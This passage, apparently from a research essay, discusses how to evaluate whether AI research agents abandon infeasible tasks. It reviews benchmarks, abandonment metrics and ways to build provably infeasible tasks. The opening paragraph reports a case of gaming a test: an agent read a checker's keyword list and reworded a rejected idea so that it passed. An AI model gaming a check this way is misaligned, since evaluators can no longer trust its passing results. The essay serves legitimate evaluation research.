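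After dropping an approach, an agent also has to avoid returning to it under another name. One AARRI-Bench task tests this by having the agent propose at least seven research directions to a program that rejects those already investigated. The agent fails if two of its proposals fall into the same category. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in one scaffold and passed in another. But in the run that passed, the agent had read the program's list of keywords and got a rejected idea accepted by rewording it, so the pass is not evidence that it was willing to give up an idea.

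### What judging someone else's logs leaves out

The agent in the dead-end task has put no work into the tuning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for escalation of commitment, the tendency to carry on with a failing course of action. The model reads about a past decision and evidence against it, then rates its intention to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else. Designers could likewise present the five tuning logs as the agent's own work or as someone else's.

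However, telling a model in one sentence that it made a decision may influence it much less than days of its own work. A stronger test would pause an agent during a project and ask whether to continue, then ask the same question of a fresh copy that sees only the experimental records. If the fresh copy chooses to stop much more often, the agent's own history is probably making it continue.

The agent in the dead-end task also receives all the evidence it needs and is asked what to do. In a real project, it would have to decide which experiments would be informative, check that they worked, and consider without prompting whether to continue. Its decision would then affect its own budget. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that leading models could allocate a budget as an abstract exercise but failed to do so when they had to decide whether building a reusable tool was worth the budget it would use.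 An agent's good advice about a budget is therefore weak evidence that it will manage one well.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded attempts by five models in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software problems and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each attempt to the model that made it and asked at every turn how much more budget the task would need. The model could also declare the task impossible.

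In attempts that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt. Even so, stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and reduced the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

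These results mostly concern the decision to stop a run. In the puzzles, searches and software problems, a task counted as impossible if the model's attempt failed, even though another attempt might have succeeded. For the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues instead made half of the targets reachable and half unreachable. They scored the models' verdicts with F1, averaged over the two kinds of target. At the first turn, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 33.3%, the same as a model that gives the same verdict every time. Over all turns they scored 63.2% and 64.9%, so the models learned something about feasibility as the work went on.

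The models also had to answer the feasibility question at every turn, so an agent that never considers feasibility unless asked could do well on this test and still waste its budget in practice.

### Several tasks, one budget

A better test would give the agent a set of research tasks, some feasible and some not, that look alike at the start. All the tasks would share one budget, and the agent could switch between them, return to a task it had set aside, or report that a goal is out of reach. The shared budget gives the agent a reason to stop, because any hour not spent on a dead end can go to a task that might succeed.

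The closest existing test is *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gives models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. In the version with tools, the agent's budget is 20% or 80% of the number of actions the model used when it had no limit. The agent marks which problem it is working on and can set one aside to try another.

Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. From these results, they calculated how each model could best have divided the shared budget. This best plan would have solved more problems than the model did in 71 of 72 comparisons. For example, GPT-5.5 with tools and the tighter budget solved an average of 1.80 of the six abstract reasoning problems, while its best plan would have solved 4.92. Claude Opus 4.8 matched its best plan in mathematics, at 4.46 problems.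 The best plan's scores are somewhat too high, because choosing the plan from only five runs per level favours problems on which the model was lucky.

The reasons for the gap resemble the two mistakes in the shadow evaluations. Wang and colleagues looked at why agents missed problems that the best plan included. With the tighter budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was that they had spent the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, four models most often missed problems because they stopped after partial progress. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 were in both groups, so the same model can persist too long under one budget and stop too early under another.

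All the problems in R³-Bench come from collections with known answers, so it can't measure whether an agent recognizes an infeasible task. It can only show that an agent neglected a problem it could have solved.

### Measuring abandonment

With infeasible tasks in the set, designers can measure four things:

- Correct abandonment is the share of infeasible tasks that the agent abandons.
- Wrongful abandonment is the share of feasible tasks that it abandons.
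- Late spending is the budget that it uses on infeasible tasks after it has enough evidence to stop.
- Lost value is the gap between what the agent achieves and what a planner who knows which tasks are feasible would achieve.

Suppose a set has five infeasible and five feasible tasks, and an agent abandons four of the infeasible tasks and two of the feasible ones. Its rate of correct abandonment is 80% and its rate of wrongful abandonment is 40%, so its score, the difference between them, is 40 percentage points. An agent that abandons everything or nothing scores zero, so a general tendency to quit or persist does not raise the score.

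To calculate the other two measures, suppose each feasible task takes 10 hours, the agent has 50 hours in total, and one hour of work on an infeasible task is enough to show that it can't be done. The agent completes three feasible tasks in 30 hours and abandons the other two after three hours each. It abandons four infeasible tasks after two hours each and spends its last six hours on the fifth.

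The agent spent 14 hours on infeasible tasks. Discovering that they were infeasible required five of those hours, so the agent spent nine hours more than necessary. A planner who knew which tasks were feasible would have completed all five feasible tasks, two more than the agent did.

Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the agent did not know in advance which tasks were feasible. Even a careful worker would have to check. They could spend an hour on each of the ten tasks, drop the five infeasible ones, and use the remaining 40 hours to finish four of the others, which need nine more hours each. Poor decisions therefore account for only one of the two lost tasks.

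| Policy | Correct abandonment | Wrongful abandonment | Difference | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which tasks are feasible | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 5 |
| Checks each task for an hour | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 4 |
| The agent in the example | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 3 |
| Never abandons a task | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.8 on average |
| Abandons every task | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that never abandons a task does badly because it spends the rest of its budget on the first infeasible task it starts. If the tasks come in random order, it completes an average of 5/6 of a task before that happens.

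The difference between the two rates is easy to understand but can be a misleading measure of judgement. In the stopping model's worked example, the solver who follows the best rule gives up on every infeasible project and also on 78% of the feasible ones, a difference of only 22 percentage points. Abandoning a feasible project is a mistake in hindsight, but it may have been the best decision on the evidence available. Designers should therefore report the value of the completed tasks alongside the two rates.

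Ten tasks are also far too few. The 95% margin of error on the 40-point difference is roughly ±55 points, so the agent might be unable to distinguish the two kinds of task. If the true rates were 80% and 40%, narrowing the margin to ±20 points would take about 39 tasks of each kind, and narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 154 of each.

### Proving that a task is infeasible

Designers can make a machine learning task provably infeasible by building a limit into the data, since trying one method after another can't prove that a task is infeasible. For example, they could randomly flip 15% of the labels in both the training and test data of a two-class dataset. Even a perfect classifier would then have an expected accuracy of 85%. If the target is 90% and the test set has 10,000 examples, luck can't make up the difference, because the standard error is less than 0.4 percentage points.

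A matching feasible task would have the same description and target but only 5% of its labels flipped. The designers would run a reference solution to confirm that 90% is achievable.

The agent also needs a fair way to find the limit. The designers could include 500 training examples twice, with each copy's label flipped independently, and state that the test labels have the same error rate. If the error rate is $\eta$, the two labels disagree with probability

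$$2\eta(1-\eta)$$

The copies disagree in 25.5% of pairs in the infeasible task and 9.5% in the feasible one, or about 128 and 48 of the 500 pairs. An accuracy of 90% requires an error rate of 10% or less, which would produce at most about 90 disagreements. An agent that compares the copies can therefore tell that the target is out of reach in the infeasible task. The designers can see in the agent's log when it made the comparison and count any later spending on the task as late.

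In most projects, no single check settles whether to stop, so it is harder to say when the evidence became sufficient. Designers could show successive parts of the log to several experts and ask when each would have stopped. They could also have the agent write a pivot policy in advance, as in Station, and check whether the agent follows it. That would measure consistency, but the policy itself could be bad.

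This construction covers only one kind of dead end, and an agent that learned to look for duplicate examples would pass without any broader judgement. Designers need several kinds of dead end, including planted nulls and missing resources. Removing resources doesn't always make a task impossible, since about one in 20 of the tasks that people checked for Cheng and colleagues could still be done.

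Limits on computing power are the most realistic reason for a task to be infeasible, but this kind of infeasibility is also the hardest to prove, because someone may find a method that needs less compute or, as with the SVAMP record in AIRS-Bench, use newer pretrained models. If nobody has completed a task, designers can call it "unsolved so far", but they shouldn't score an agent as if the task were certainly infeasible.

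### What to tell the agent, and what it might learn

An agent that isn't told some tasks are infeasible may assume they are all feasible and therefore never abandon one. Telling it the share of infeasible tasks lets designers check how it uses evidence, but not whether it would have considered infeasibility on its own.

Evaluators could run some task sets without telling the agent what share of the tasks is feasible and others with different stated shares, as in the proposed test of the information effect. Suppose that an agent gets a disappointing result that is three times as likely on an infeasible task as on a feasible one. If 80% of the tasks are feasible, the probability that this one is feasible falls to 57%, and continuing may well be sensible. If only 20% are feasible, it falls to 8%. An agent that responds to the result in the same way in both sets is not using the information it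 was given.

If each set had a fixed number of infeasible tasks, say five, an agent that knew this and had already identified all five could be sure that the rest were feasible. Designers can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each task, whether to use the feasible or the infeasible version. Before the test, they should also ask a model to guess from the descriptions alone which tasks are infeasible. If it does better than chance, the descriptions contain clues to which tasks are feasible.

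Training on a mix of feasible and infeasible tasks could teach an agent the proportion of each instead of how to tell them apart. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict feasibility using only reinforcement learning, it either called everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Training on worked examples first prevented this. But when they tested trained models in a different setting, the models earned only 17% to 36% of their original reward. A test of abandonment should therefore include kinds of dead end that the agent hasn't met in training.

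An agent could learn to give every task a quick trial, but this policy works only when a short trial is informative. Wang and colleagues required agents to try every problem before working longer on any of them. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on programming sets from 2.60 to 4.10 problems and also helped the other two models there. But it reduced Hy-3's average on abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48. They think the rule helped in programming because compiling and testing code quickly shows whether an approach is promising. Machine learning experiments often give slower and noisier feedback.

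The work needed for such a test depends mainly on how designers obtain the tasks. Under ResearchGym's limits of $10 and 12 hours per task, running one agent on 39 tasks of each kind would take at most $780 in model calls and 936 hours of computing. Finding 78 suitable tasks would take much more work if designers started from published papers, since Garikaparthi and colleagues kept only five out of 1,387. Designers can produce many tasks from one dataset by changing the error rate and the target, but the results would then depend heavily on that dataset.

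### Can preference models measure part of this skill?

An agent that could predict which experiments will succeed could more easily decide what to abandon. Foster and colleagues added an AI Research Preference Model, which makes a related prediction, to an agent for AIRS-Bench. At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate solutions, and the preference model chooses one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The model reads the plans, the code and the results of earlier solutions. A second version also runs pilot experiments for up to five minutes, usually with less data or shorter training.

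The agent's average normalized score was 0.684 without a preference model, 0.711 with the version that only reads and 0.729 with the version that runs pilots. Foster and colleagues also built an idealized selector that runs every candidate but counts only the time spent on the one it chooses, and it scored 0.748. The version that runs pilots therefore closed about 70% of the gap between using no preference model and using the idealized selector. The evidence for an improvement is modest. A run with either preference model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the 95% intervals only just exclude 50%.

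Foster and colleagues also tested the choices directly on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier searches, excluding near-ties. They counted a choice as correct if that candidate, or a later solution developed from it, reached the higher score. Three leading models that only read the candidates were right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78.5% with five-minute pilots and 84.0% with four hours. Short pilots can therefore be informative in machine learning, at least when the candidates aren't nearly tied.

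This is a good measure of part of the skill of changing an approach, since an agent that backtracks has to choose what to try next. It doesn't measure the decision to drop a goal, because the preference model always chooses a candidate, even if all 15 are hopeless. Foster and colleagues used rankings because language models had been unreliable at predicting actual scores in their early experiments. But an agent deciding whether to drop a goal needs information about whether any candidate can reach the target, which a ranking doesn't provide.

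Designers could extend the method by adding a candidate, "keep the current best solution and stop". This would be the correct choice for the preference model whenever no other candidate led to enough improvement to justify the extra work. Part of the decision to stop would then become a comparison, which language models seem to handle better than predicting a score.

Records of earlier searches could supply some of the answers, but they are biased, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. The agent mostly developed solutions with good early scores, so a solution that started badly had little chance to improve. If the agent dropped a promising solution after one poor result, the record would make the decision look correct. To find out how often this happens, designers would have to choose some abandoned solutions at random and make the agent continue with them. That would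 add to the test's already heavy computing needs, since one full evaluation of a preference model uses 200 high-end graphics processors for 24 hours.
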